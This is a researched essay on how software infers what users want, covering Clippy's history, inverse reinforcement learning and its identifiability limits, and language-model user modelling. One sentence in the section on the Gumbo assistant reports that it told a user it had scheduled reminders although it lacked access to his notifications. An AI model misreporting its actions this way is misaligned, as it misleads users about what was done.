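Excel's developers made a special version of the program that reported simple events, such as opening a menu, closing a dialog box or selecting a chart. The researchers wrote a small language for combining these into more meaningful events. A designer could specify several events in a certain order, one event repeated a certain number of times within a period, or a certain number of seconds in which the user did nothing. Opening several menus in quick succession could count as "menu surfing", for example. *Intelligent user assistance facility*, a patent filed in 1996 by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, describes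 a user who double-clicks on a bar chart and then pauses. Together, these two events suggest that she doesn't know how to change the chart.

The combined events fed into a Bayesian network, the same kind of belief network that Goldman and Charniak used for reading stories. Lumière's network for Excel covered about 40 problems that users might have. It linked each one to the user's actions, her expertise and the difficulty of her task. A pause was evidence that she wanted help, but the network also allowed for the possibility that she was distracted. If she had been searching through menus just before she paused, she was more likely to be stuck.

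A user who selected a chart ten minutes ago may have moved on, so the researchers made old evidence count for less. An action kept its full effect for a set time or number of further actions. After that, its likelihood moved gradually towards the value it would have had if the user had never done it.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one user in ten needs help with charts. Of those users, 80% have just selected a chart, compared with 10% of everyone else. When a user selects a chart, the probability that she needs this help rises from 0.10 to 0.47. Suppose also that over the next ten actions, each likelihood moves halfway to the probability of not having selected a chart. For users who need the help, it falls from 0.8 halfway to 0.2, and for the others it rises from 0.1 halfway to 0.9. Both are now 0.5, so the selection no longer affects the estimate, and the probability that she needs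 help is back to 0.10. If she doesn't return to the chart, the likelihoods eventually reach 0.2 and 0.9, and the probability falls to about 0.02.

Users could also type questions. The program recognised about 600 terms. It multiplied the probabilities based on the user's words by those based on her actions, giving each a weight. If she had just selected a chart and typed a question about changing colours, help with chart colours would move up the list.

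The network also calculated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. If this probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the window included a slider, so users could change the threshold by choosing "bother me less" or "bother me more". If they ignored the window, it disappeared after a brief apology, and the program did not offer help again until its list of most likely topics had changed.

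### What Microsoft shipped

The Office Assistant covered far more goals than the prototype but used much less evidence about each user.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | About 40 problems | Up to thousands in each program |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, very recent actions |
| Evidence from the document | State of the spreadsheet's data | Detailed information about the current view and document |
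| Typed questions | Combined with the user's actions | Analysed separately from actions |
| Expertise | A stored profile, updated as the user completed tasks | None |
| Offering help unasked | When a probability passed the user's threshold | Separate, simpler rules |

The last row matters most for the Assistant's reputation. The Bayesian part of the Assistant made suggestions only when the user asked for them. In Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky gives the example of someone who selects Print, cancels, selects Print again and then clicks the Assistant, which suggests help with printing. Users could also ask how to send Christmas cards to all their contacts, and the Assistant would direct them to "mail merge", a feature they might never have found by that name.

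The Office team also made the character appear without being asked, using fairly simple rules to decide when. Horvitz writes that as soon as the researchers heard of this plan, they worried it would distract people. Salon (1997) reported that he also played down how much intelligent work the Assistant could do.

Sinofsky remembers differently who was responsible. In Hardcore Software, he says he was hurt when one of the researchers later told an interviewer that the trouble was that Office hadn't used enough of their technology. He saw the Assistant as much their work as his team's. Both men had reputations to protect, but the researchers' paper, published the year after the release, lists the parts Microsoft left out, and Sinofsky doesn't dispute that list.

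### Why people disliked it

The most notorious rule was in Word. If someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant appeared with the message "Looks like you're trying to write a letter." Sinofsky calls this "the mistake". Luke Swartz, who studied the Assistant for his Stanford thesis, also considered the letter feature its main fault, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*.

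Office's rule for offering help with letters correctly identified the user's goal, since someone who types "Dear Mr Patel" is almost certainly writing a letter. The mistake was to assume that the user therefore needed help. Lumière's designers had distinguished goals from needs, which they defined as information or automated actions that would save the user time or effort. One Harvard student told a newspaper that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two". Anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated series of screens, with options that mostly went unused.

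Poor inference was a problem elsewhere. Sinofsky says the Bayesian approach proved inadequate because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. Nass adds in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that users who rephrased a question after an unhelpful answer got the same answer again. But poor inference can't explain why people hated the letter offer, which they mention most. It also doesn't follow that Lumière's full network would have done better, because the paper gives no figures for how often the prototype guessed right.

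*Be Quiet?*, by Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, tested whether people simply dislike advice they haven't asked for. In the study, 49 students used an unfamiliar text editor to make the changes marked on a document. Some had a printed manual. Others had an animated face that answered spoken questions, and for 15 of them it also made suggestions. A hidden experimenter controlled the face, so the advice was always competent.

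Of those 15 students, 12 liked the suggestions, and the group strongly agreed that they came at the right time. They found the assistant no more intrusive than did the students whose assistant only answered questions. Yet everyone in the two assistant groups knew Clippy, and most had a low opinion of it. Only 4 of the 18 students who were asked after working without suggestions said they would have wanted any. So people may dislike good unrequested advice less than they expect to.

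The experiment was easier than real life, though. The hidden experimenter knew which changes the students had to make, and could suggest only five commands. The assistant also could not suggest a command twice, or one the student had already used or asked about, so the students' approval may have depended on good timing, the lack of repetition, or both. The suggestions did not make students faster on average, either. Students who received them finished in an average of 874 seconds, compared with 805 for those with the manual, a difference small enough to be chance.

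A follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance* (Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone, 2004), tested the effect of worse advice. When half of the assistant's answers to questions were wrong, students rated the answers 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.4 when all of them were right. But when half of its unrequested suggestions were irrelevant, their rating hardly changed, from 4.6 to 4.2. Students said that nobody could guess correctly every time. With about ten people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that bad guesses alone explain Clippy's reputation.

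The students could also easily ignore this assistant, because it spoke from a corner of the screen while they carried on typing. Four of them complained that Clippy put up text they had to deal with. Lumière's designers had tried to avoid this with a window that closed itself.

Clippy also had no memory of refusals. Nass, a Stanford researcher whose work had influenced the Assistant's design, points out that it kept offering to help with letters however often the user declined. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a note by historians of computing, reports a Microsoft engineer's remark that the company had optimised the Assistant for first-time use. That would help explain why it did well in early tests, as Sinofsky insists it did. A person in a one-hour test would see the letter offer once or twice, while an office worker might see it every day for a year. Horvitz (1999) later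 listed memory of recent interactions as a principle for such systems. None of these sources describes an experiment that tested the effect of giving Clippy a memory of refusals without changing anything else.

Some people disliked the paper clip character itself. In the 2004 experiment, students who thought the face looked better also found the assistant friendlier and more intelligent, while their speed at the task had no clear connection with either rating. The face may not have caused these opinions, since people who like an assistant may also rate its face more highly. But four students said they had come to like the Office Assistant after replacing the paper clip with another character, such as the cat or the dog, even though the inference behind it was the same. Swartz, in *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, also found that an assistant's appearance, behaviour and label could affect how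 people responded.

Nass went further and made Clippy popular without improving its inference. In his version, Clippy asked whether its advice had been helpful. If the user clicked "no", Clippy said it was angry and opened an email so that they could complain to Microsoft together. All 25 people who saw this version loved it, but they encountered it only as a novelty and might have liked it less after repeated use.

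The best-supported explanation is that the Assistant offered help users didn't need and constantly repeated itself, and that its character made this more irritating. Microsoft eventually shipped Office XP with the Assistant switched off and, according to Computerwoche, advertised the change with an anti-Clippy website.

### Inferring how people feel about being helped

Clippy's rules treated everyone who typed "Dear" alike, although a nervous beginner might have welcomed the offer of help. In *Who's Asking For Help?*, Hui and Boutilier (2006) built a program that tried to infer which users would welcome help. It ran in a text editor and could suggest ways to complete the word the user was typing.

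The program estimated four things about the user: how frustrated she was, how much she needed help, how easily she got distracted and how much she liked to work independently. Her frustration and need for help could change from moment to moment, while the other two stayed fixed. Rapid mouse clicks suggested frustration, and erasing a lot of text suggested that she needed help. A pause could mean that she needed help or was distracted. The program then compared the likely benefit of a suggestion with how much the interruption would disrupt this user.

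In simulations with 36 types of user, the program always identified the right type, usually within 20 to 150 words. This was a fairly easy test, because the simulated users behaved according to the program's own model. The results still show why one policy can't suit everyone. On the researchers' scale of benefits and costs, constant suggestions scored 1.64 per step with a needy, dependent user and −10.29 with a very independent one. The adaptive program scored 0.93 and −2.15 with the same two users. For the independent user, it did much better than constant suggestions but worse than making no suggestions, which scored 0, presumably because it had to make a few unwanted suggestions before it could infer that he didn't want help.

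Real users were harder to interpret. The researchers collected data from 45 people typing on an unfamiliar keyboard layout, and provoked them with sticky keys, delays, pop-up distractions and difficult words. Frustrated people rarely did anything physical like hammering the keys. They mostly paused, showed nothing, or sighed, and the program had no way to detect sighs.

Four people then tried the adaptive program and three simpler policies. Three of them liked constant suggestions best, although they typed fastest with none. The program had correctly inferred that they were needy and dependent, but it still held back some suggestions because the researchers had set values for the benefits and drawbacks in advance, and these values didn't match what the users wanted. Slow software also made the adaptive program less appealing.

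The fourth person preferred the policies that always or never made suggestions, because he couldn't predict when the adaptive ones would make them. More accurate inference might not have satisfied him, since a program that adapts to a user's mood can change its behaviour for reasons the user can't see.

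## Why is inference so much harder when goals cannot be listed in advance?

Office had thousands of help topics, but they were all listed in advance. People also ask assistants to plan a wedding, deal with a landlord or make a website look less boring, and nobody could list beforehand everything they might want. The user's real goal may therefore not be among the candidates a program considers, in which case the program can only choose a wrong one.

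A more basic problem, which exists even at a copier, is that behaviour alone is never enough to determine what someone wants. Designers of closed systems get round this by assuming that people act fairly sensibly towards some goal on the list. In those systems the assumption is usually true enough that nobody notices it.

### Any behaviour fits many goals

AI researchers call the general version of the task inverse reinforcement learning. The program looks for a reward function instead of picking from a list of goals. A reward function gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. A goal is a simple case, where the function gives 1 to actions that achieve the goal and 0 to all others.

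In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them. If a woman cares about nothing, nothing she does is a mistake, so a zero reward explains making coffee, hiding biscuits and standing still equally well.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding a further criterion. Their method selects the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This sensible rule, which the researchers had to supply themselves, excludes a reward of zero because zero makes all the alternatives equally good.

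Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what the person prefers. Observing the person in other environments can clear up some of the rest. If a man always takes the stairs to the first floor, he may like the exercise or hate waiting for the lift, and an observer could find out by following him to a building where he never has to wait for the lift. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

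But the observer can only learn from the second building by assuming something about how the man's wants lead to his actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. It includes all of a person's good sense, biases and mistakes. They found that an observer who doesn't know the planner can infer almost nothing about what the person wants.

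Suppose a woman has coffee instead of tea every afternoon. Here are three explanations:

| Her rewards | How she chooses | What she does | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee 1, tea 0 | Takes the drink with the highest reward | Has coffee | Bring her coffee |
| Coffee −1, tea 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest reward | Has coffee | Bring her tea |
| Coffee 0, tea 0 | Has coffee out of habit, whatever the rewards | Has coffee | Nothing, since she doesn't mind |

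The second row describes a perfectly anti-rational person, someone who always does the opposite of what they want. Nobody is like this all the time, but many smokers would like to stop, so an observer can't assume that people want whatever they keep doing.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because every row predicts more coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict everything the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward, as the habit does. The behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

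The formula that Baker and colleagues use for inverse planning has the same ambiguity. The probability of an action depends on β × V, where β is how rational the person is and V is the value of the action to her. Reversing the sign of both leaves their product, and so every probability, unchanged. Designers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people are at least somewhat more likely to do what serves their goals. This assumption is reasonable, but watching people's actions couldn't confirm it.

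### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. One might hope that it would get rid of the anti-rational coffee drinker. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out, and their argument goes roughly like this:

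1. A full explanation consists of a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The habit explanation is just that description plus a reward of zero, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.
3. The anti-rational explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so those two are about the same length.
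4. The sensible explanation has to be longer than the habit, because it also specifies which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are.

Simplicity therefore favours the habit, and it can't tell the sensible explanation from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann's fourth step is a conjecture, though they give good reasons for it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of what somebody wants would have to separate the effect of the digits on each price from the effect of liking the goods. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own minds after hearing an argument. Someone could also invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character,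 so Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages.

The argument also applies to physics, but it matters more for a helper than for a physicist. A physicist can describe a falling stone by the law of gravity and a starting position, or by a single "law" that the stone does exactly what it did. The shortest programs for the two are about equally long, yet nobody concludes that gravity is unknowable, because the physicist can predict the stone's path either way. A helper needs to separate the woman's goals from her mistakes, because it is supposed to serve what she wants without copying what she gets wrong.

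Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. If someone picks up a hot pan and drops it on her foot, everyone present assumes she didn't want to. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think a program would need some of them built in.

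### How accurate do the assumptions have to be?

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), most programs for inverse reinforcement learning make one of three assumptions: that people always take the best action, that they take better actions more often (as in the formula with β), or that they trade off reward against keeping their behaviour varied. Real people don't fit any of these descriptions, so the model of the person is always somewhat wrong.

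Sometimes this hardly matters. Suppose a woman takes the stairs nine times out of ten. The formula implies that the stairs are worth 2.2 units more to her than the lift if β is 1, and 4.4 units more if β is 0.5. A program with the wrong β gets the size of her preference wrong but still infers correctly that she prefers the stairs. Now suppose she takes the stairs because she wrongly believes the lift is broken. A program whose model doesn't allow for false beliefs will get her preference backwards. Skalse and Abate make this distinction precise. In the stricter of their two definitions, a model is robust to an error if the program would still infer a reward function that ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true one.

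Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it is possible to construct small biases that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong.

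But Hong and colleagues had chosen those biases to do as much damage as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward's error. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who were asking what can go wrong in general. Which result is the better guide depends on what people's mistakes are like. Skalse and Abate cite one experimental study, by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models caused large errors but more accurate models caused smaller ones. That is some reason to think better models of people are worth the effort.

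A better model might assume that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour this idea, which psychologists call resource rationality, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Someone who takes the same route to work every day may be saving herself the trouble of planning. The assumption allows for many mistakes without modelling each bias separately, and it gives more weight to choices people have thought about longer. It also excludes the anti-rational coffee drinker, who uses her brainpower to get what she doesn't want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it "may" avoid the problem of unidentifiable preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann were more doubtful, because explaining biases this way seemed extremely difficult in practice.

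A program could instead learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning how people plan and what they want in two separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties. The approach also has a problem in principle, because a program that can learn any kind of bias could learn that people are anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann thought it promising to start by assuming that people are roughly rational and let the program adjust from there, but that is another normative assumption.

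The observer can also use other evidence, especially what people say. If the woman mentions that she is trying to give up coffee, her remark is more informative than observing another hundred coffee breaks. The remark is itself behaviour, though, and a perfectly anti-rational person would say the opposite of what she meant. People's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions. Still, it is much safer to assume that people usually mean what they say than to assume that they want whatever they do.

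In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate write that nobody will realistically eliminate ambiguity and wrong models, "except possibly in very narrow domains". A copier is a very narrow domain, because a designer who assumes that its users want copies will rarely be wrong.

### Becoming certain of a wrong goal

Even a perfect model of how people pursue their goals can't identify a goal that is missing from the list. Suppose a household robot considers two goals, cooking dinner and tidying the kitchen, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The woman it is watching is packing because she is moving house. She does ten things, such as taking pans out of a cupboard, and each has a probability of 0.3 if she is cooking dinner and 0.2 if she is tidying the kitchen.

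Each action multiplies the odds in favour of X by 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5. Ten actions multiply them by 1.5 ten times over, which comes to about 58:

P(X | ten actions) = 58 ÷ (58 + 1) ≈ 0.98

So the robot is 98% sure that she is cooking dinner, up from 60% after the first action, and after twenty it would be 99.97% sure. More evidence usually corrects a bad guess, but here it makes the robot more confident in one, because neither goal explains her behaviour well and Bayes' rule only compares them with each other.

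If packing had been on the list, the robot would soon have judged it more likely than cooking, even from a very low prior. The same happened in the copier example with the belief that pages go in one at a time. Because packing is not on the list, the robot cannot reach the right answer.

The robot could, however, calculate that something is wrong. Suppose she had three possible actions at each step. Somebody choosing at random would have taken the observed action a third of the time, which is more often than somebody cooking dinner would have. So we can add a third hypothesis, that she is acting at random as far as the robot can tell, and give all three the same prior. After ten actions, "random" has a probability of 74% and cooking only 26%. This means that the robot's original list doesn't explain what she is doing, not that she is really acting at random.

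A wrong goal still passes this check as long as it fits the observed actions better than chance. If she had ten possible actions at each step, random choice would give each observed action a probability of only 0.1. Cooking would easily explain her actions better, and the robot would again be about 98% sure of it.

### Testing the check on a robot arm

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a more refined version of this check. They point out that even methods that keep track of uncertainty ask which hypothesis is correct, and never whether any of them is. Their program treats β as unknown and infers it together with the goal:

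P(goal, β | actions) ∝ P(goal, β) × P(actions | goal, β)

If some goal makes the person's actions look efficient, the program infers a high β for that goal. If her actions look like poor choices under every goal the program considers, β is low for all of them. A low β usually means that the person is careless, but Bobu and colleagues take it as a sign that the program doesn't have the right goal.

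In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, passing a laptop on the way. The program had a short list of things people might care about, including the cup's distance from the laptop and its height above the table. When people tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right goal with a high β. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the list, β was low for every goal, correctly indicating that the list lacked the goal they had in mind.

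In another test, the arm's start and end points stayed the same, but people began from a different position and again tried to keep the coffee away from their bodies. Some of their movements happened to keep the cup away from the laptop too, and from one of these the program inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people moved the cup away from themselves and straight past the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly gave a low β. A wrong goal can fit a person's behaviour well by coincidence, and it takes varied behaviour to show that the goal is wrong.

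The check can also fail in the other direction. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, as they normally would when putting down a coffee. The program's ideal movement was to drop straight to the tabletop and then slide along it. The program had the right goal but couldn't clearly identify it from one demonstration. All 12 together were enough.

Bobu and colleagues also tested the check on a robot that used it while learning. Another 12 people pushed the robot's arm to correct its movements. The arm carried the cup too high in some tasks and held it at the wrong angle in others. A correction counted as well explained if the push efficiently changed something on the program's list. For example, pushing the arm straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table, but pushing it sideways is not.

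When the cup's angle was not on the program's list of goals, the ordinary method treated people's attempts to straighten the cup as corrections to its height. The arm started drifting up and down, and people had to undo changes they had never asked for. With the check, the program largely ignored pushes that none of its listed goals could explain, and the arm stayed significantly closer to the movement people were trying to teach it (p = 0.001). When the relevant goal was on the list, the check made no significant difference to learning.

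People noticed that the robot made fewer unwanted changes, but they did not feel that it understood them significantly better. They were right, because its model still did not include their preference about the angle of the cup. The check limits the damage when a goal is missing from the model, but someone still has to add the goal.

### A long list is not the same as an open one

A program can handle an enormous number of possible goals if they have enough structure, so the number of goals alone doesn't explain why open-ended settings are hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, where there are around 10^400 possible goals. The assistant can still infer something about the goal from what the person does, because houses have a regular structure and half a wall is good evidence of where the other half will go.

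People can also infer goals without a list. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched animations of someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. Ramírez and Geffner's program had about 20 candidate words for a similar puzzle. In this study, the word could be any English word of three to eight letters, and the blocks in each scene could spell between 145 and 807 of them. Viewers typed their guesses as the stack grew and could delete them later.

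The researchers propose that people think of a few likely goals and reject those that don't make sense. If somebody puts I on top of N and K, "pink" comes to mind. If she then puts T on top of P, "pink" is still a natural way to finish "ink", but she has just covered the P she would need. Someone who wanted to spell "pink" wouldn't do that, so the viewer drops the guess.

A program that worked this way matched people's guesses best when it kept only two candidates at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, its similarity to people was between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many candidates it kept. A program that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and one that guessed without checking whether the moves made sense scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, and the researchers had excluded about a fifth of the responses because people hadn't kept their guesses up to date. The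 mistakes are better evidence. In one scene, the early moves only prepared for later ones but looked like the start of a word, and both the people and the program kept "atom" and "custom" as guesses for too long. The program that considered every word shouldn't make this mistake.

This is probably close to what a good helper does in an open-ended setting. But viewers knew that the goal was an English word, so a dictionary contained every possible answer. If the person had been sorting the blocks by colour, or hiding the letter Q from her brother, the dictionary would have been useless. A setting is open-ended when nobody can say beforehand what kind of goal the person will have.

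Formal work on assistance often assumes a known set of possible goals. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one objective that only the person knows, and the machine has to infer it from what she does. Most studies before *AssistanceZero* gave the machine only a few possible objectives to choose from. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines the game with a given set, and works through an example with two possible goals. That is fine for studying how the two players should cooperate, but it assumes that the person's actual goal is already in the set.

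### Goals within goals

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to order a certain brand of cake mix, but the shop has run out. If her goal is to have cake mix, the assistant should order another brand. If she needs a cake tomorrow, a bakery could deliver one. If the cake is for her son's birthday, he might be just as happy with ice cream. But if she is looking forward to baking with him, a finished cake would spoil the plan. She has several of these goals at once.

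The copier and kitchen examples used Bayes' rule to divide probability between alternative goals. But when one goal is part of another, a person can hold both at once. Ordering the mix is equally good evidence for all the nested goals, and the assistant doesn't need to choose between them until something goes wrong. Then it has to work out which goals a substitute would still serve. Suchman noticed the same thing at the copier, where two women still wanted copies of a bound journal but no longer wanted to take the next step towards making them.

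In a closed domain, a designer can stop at a convenient level of goal and ignore the reasons behind it. Bluebonnet could work without any information about why someone wanted five copies. The designer of a general assistant has no natural place to stop, because the birthday party may itself be part of an attempt to make peace with the grandparents.

### Goals that don't exist yet

In the cases so far, the person knew what she wanted and the program had to find out. But often the person hasn't decided. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for cake ingredients. She then says it should be a vanilla cake for 12. When the assistant asks a question, she adds that it can't contain dairy, and later she asks for particular brands. No assistant could have inferred all this from her first message, because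 she hadn't decided some of it yet.

Changes like this also make old evidence misleading. Suppose she puts butter in her basket, then remembers that one of the guests can't have dairy. A program that assumes one fixed goal will count the butter as evidence against a dairy-free cake. Baker and colleagues' model allowed an alien's goal to change, but only to another of the three goals marked on the screen.

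*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) argues that people normally don't have a complete ranking of everything that could happen. Instead, they work out preferences when they need them, by judging their options in several ways (is it healthy, is it kind, can I afford it?) and trying to weigh these judgments against each other, which sometimes fails. Somebody may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is likely to be poor, and moving to a country where she would be comfortable but have no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor regard them as equally good. A program that scores both will still rank one higher, and the ranking will look like a preference it discovered in her.

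They accept that a single score is often good enough. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort. Ma and colleagues use grocery shopping to illustrate the opposite point, but both can be right, because a shopper may know exactly how much more she would pay for better butter without having realised that she shouldn't buy any.

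People's values also change over longer periods. They learn new things, reconsider, get used to what is available, or set out to change themselves, as when someone takes up the piano to appreciate music more. An assistant that helps someone for years then has to decide which version of the person to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that even serving a person's current preferences could shift those preferences in ways the person wouldn't want. More accurate inference won't settle which version to serve, because the assistant may know exactly what the person wanted last year and what they want now, and still have to choose between the two.

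### Facts that nobody recorded

A person's reasons may also lie outside anything the program can observe. Suppose the woman needs one cake for the party but orders two, because she promised the other to a neighbour over the garden fence. A program that has only her guest list and her order will probably treat the second cake as an accidental click, and may cancel it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a standard reward function can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise. It scores each moment by the situation at that moment, so the promise counts only if the designer has included it in the description of the situation. In a closed domain, the designer knows roughly what to include. For a copier, the description needs the position of the document handler but not the history of the user's friendships. For a general assistant, almost any fact about the user's life could matter, and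 most of those facts were never on a computer.

### Letting the list grow

Ma and colleagues propose changing the assistance game to allow for some of this. They replace the single fixed objective with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. Their program, GOOD, uses a language model to suggest new goals after each exchange, written in ordinary language, such as "no dairy". It removes goals that no longer seem likely or that it has already achieved. To rank the rest, one version has the language model compare two sets of goals at a time and keeps score as in a tournament.

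In a small test, the researchers had the program rank candidate answers to 30 multiple-choice questions. When they gave it 20 candidates that were certain to include the right answer, the tournament picked a right answer every time, while simpler ways of asking the language model scored between 56% and 63%. When a language model made up the candidates from the question, so that the right answer might be missing, the tournament's score fell to 33%, and every other method scored between 27% and 37%. Ranking the candidates well evidently helped little once the right one might be missing. However, these were quiz questions, and a user who sees that an assistant has misunderstood can correct it.

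The researchers also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and programming. At least one version did as well as or better than assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. Another language model scored the methods, and its ranking mostly matched people's on the samples that people also scored. But language models also played the users, each working from a written profile. Their preferences came out gradually, as a real shopper's might, but had been written down before the conversation started.

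## How well do language models infer intentions by watching people work?

Real shoppers don't come with a written profile, so an assistant has to learn about them in some other way, such as by watching what they do on their computers and phones. A screenshot can show what someone is reading, whom she is writing to and which button she has just pressed. A series of screenshots can also show what she did an hour ago. Bluebonnet, by contrast, detected little more than the positions of the copier's parts and kept almost no record of what had happened before.

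Language models make this evidence usable. They have learned from huge amounts of text what people commonly want and how they try to get it, so designers don't have to list every goal and the steps towards it. A model that receives a picture of a wedding invitation can suggest that the guest may need a suit, although nobody programmed it to connect weddings with suits. In principle, a model can consider any intention that can be described in a sentence, but it still has to come up with the right one.

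### From a screenshot to a suggestion

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues describe a system that works this way. (Eric Horvitz had earlier worked on Lumière.) It goes through these steps:

1. When the user types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot. A model that accepts images transcribes the screen and describes what the user did.
2. A privacy check decides whether to keep the description.
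3. A language model writes statements about the user, each with its reasoning and a confidence from 1 to 10. It also estimates how fast each statement will go out of date. "Is a PhD student" lasts longer than "is debugging a memory leak".
4. The program looks up related statements from earlier, and the language model revises them. For example, it had noted that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. When he also sent some to a colleague during a meeting, it changed this to "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised its confidence from 6 to 10.
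5. An assistant called Gumbo uses the statements to generate suggestions. It shows one if the likely benefit outweighs the cost of interrupting, and does what it safely can itself, such as searching the web.

When a wedding invitation appeared on Shaikh's screen, the system could be certain that he was invited. It guessed, with a confidence of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, that he needed to buy or rent a suit. Gumbo then found somewhere to rent one within his budget.

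The program has the language model generate these confidences directly instead of calculating them by Bayes' rule. They are therefore useful only if they match how often the statements turn out to be true.

To check this, the researchers ran the system on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, who then judged ten of its statements each. The participants marked 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), where lower is better. The system scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.18 it would have got by giving every statement a confidence of 0.76.

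In a second study, five people who knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of its statements accurate, but its confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than if it had given every statement a confidence of 0.5. Most of the error came from underconfidence. That is safer than overconfidence, but an assistant that relied on these confidence scores would often hold back when it was right.

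Accuracy is also an easy standard to meet, because a statement as vague as "is using their computer" would count as accurate. Versions of the system that couldn't look up earlier statements were about as accurate, at 73% to 74%, but people who compared the statements preferred the full system's.

Suggestions are a harder test. The five people rated a quarter of them 6 or 7 out of 7. One person got a plan for moving house that accounted for her budget, roommate and moving date, even though half of her conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Gumbo told one man that it had scheduled reminders for him, although it had no access to his notifications. It also tended to suggest things that people had just finished doing.

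### Guessing when someone wants help, and with what

In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on recordings of more than 500 hours of real computer work, mostly by students. They divided the recordings into 28,528 events. In about a quarter of these, the person was using an AI tool such as a chatbot, which the researchers took as a sign that the person wanted help.

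In the first task, a model received the previous five minutes of a person's activity and had to predict whether the person wanted help now. In about half of the test moments, the person did turn to an AI. The rest were similar moments when the person didn't, so random guessing would be right half of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best without extra training, with 64.4% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini got 54.9% because it would have offered help at about nine in ten moments.

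Researchers often summarise such results with an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of offers that the person wanted, with recall, the share of wanted moments that the program caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 69.5%, only slightly above the roughly 66.7% that a program would get on this test by offering help at every moment.

The wording of the instructions could matter more than the choice of model. When Tang and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step first, the share of moments at which it offered help fell from about nine in ten to about one in four, and its accuracy fell below 50%. They found that this kind of prompt could lead models to imagine future problems instead of judging what the person needed now.

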